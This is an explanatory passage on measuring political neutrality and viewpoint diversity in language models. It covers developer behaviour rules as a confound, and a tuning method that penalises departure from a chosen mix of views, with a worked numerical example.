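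*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, models that covered more views tended to be less politically neutral (a moderate negative correlation). A bland, centrist reply can leave out the views on either side. Telling a model to be even-handed could therefore make it sound less partisan without making it better at representing disagreement.

Developers' written rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, also affect these results. Dierking and colleagues point out that a model can follow such rules only if it recognises which one applies, and their experiments suggest that heavy one-sided training could weaken a related skill. The rules also confound studies of finished chatbots, because an instruction may explain either a refusal to take sides or a firm answer on a subject where the developer has decided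 what the model should say.

Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers choose how often each view should appear. Their method adds a penalty to the usual tuning objective for departing from a chosen mix of views, q. If w is the weight of this penalty and p is the mix that ordinary tuning would aim for, the new optimum is

$$p_{\mathrm{new}} \propto p^{\,\beta/(\beta+w)}\, q^{\,w/(\beta+w)}$$

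Suppose raters split 80/20 between two views and the reference model gives each the same probability. With a beta of 0.1, the target of ordinary tuning is a model that expresses the majority view 99.9999% of the time. If the developer wants an even mix and sets w to 0.1, the majority view's share falls only to 99.9%. With w at 0.9, it falls to 80%, which happens to match the raters' split.

The added penalty is also a reverse KL, from the model's mix of views to the chosen one, so reverse KL can preserve minority views when its target includes them. In two small trials with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers rewarded one side of one value opposition while bringing the model's mix of views on another closer to their chosen target. The developer must still choose the target mix, q. An opinion poll, a panel of experts and an even split could each give a different q, and matching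 any of them would control how often the model expresses a view without making its confidence in that view more accurate.
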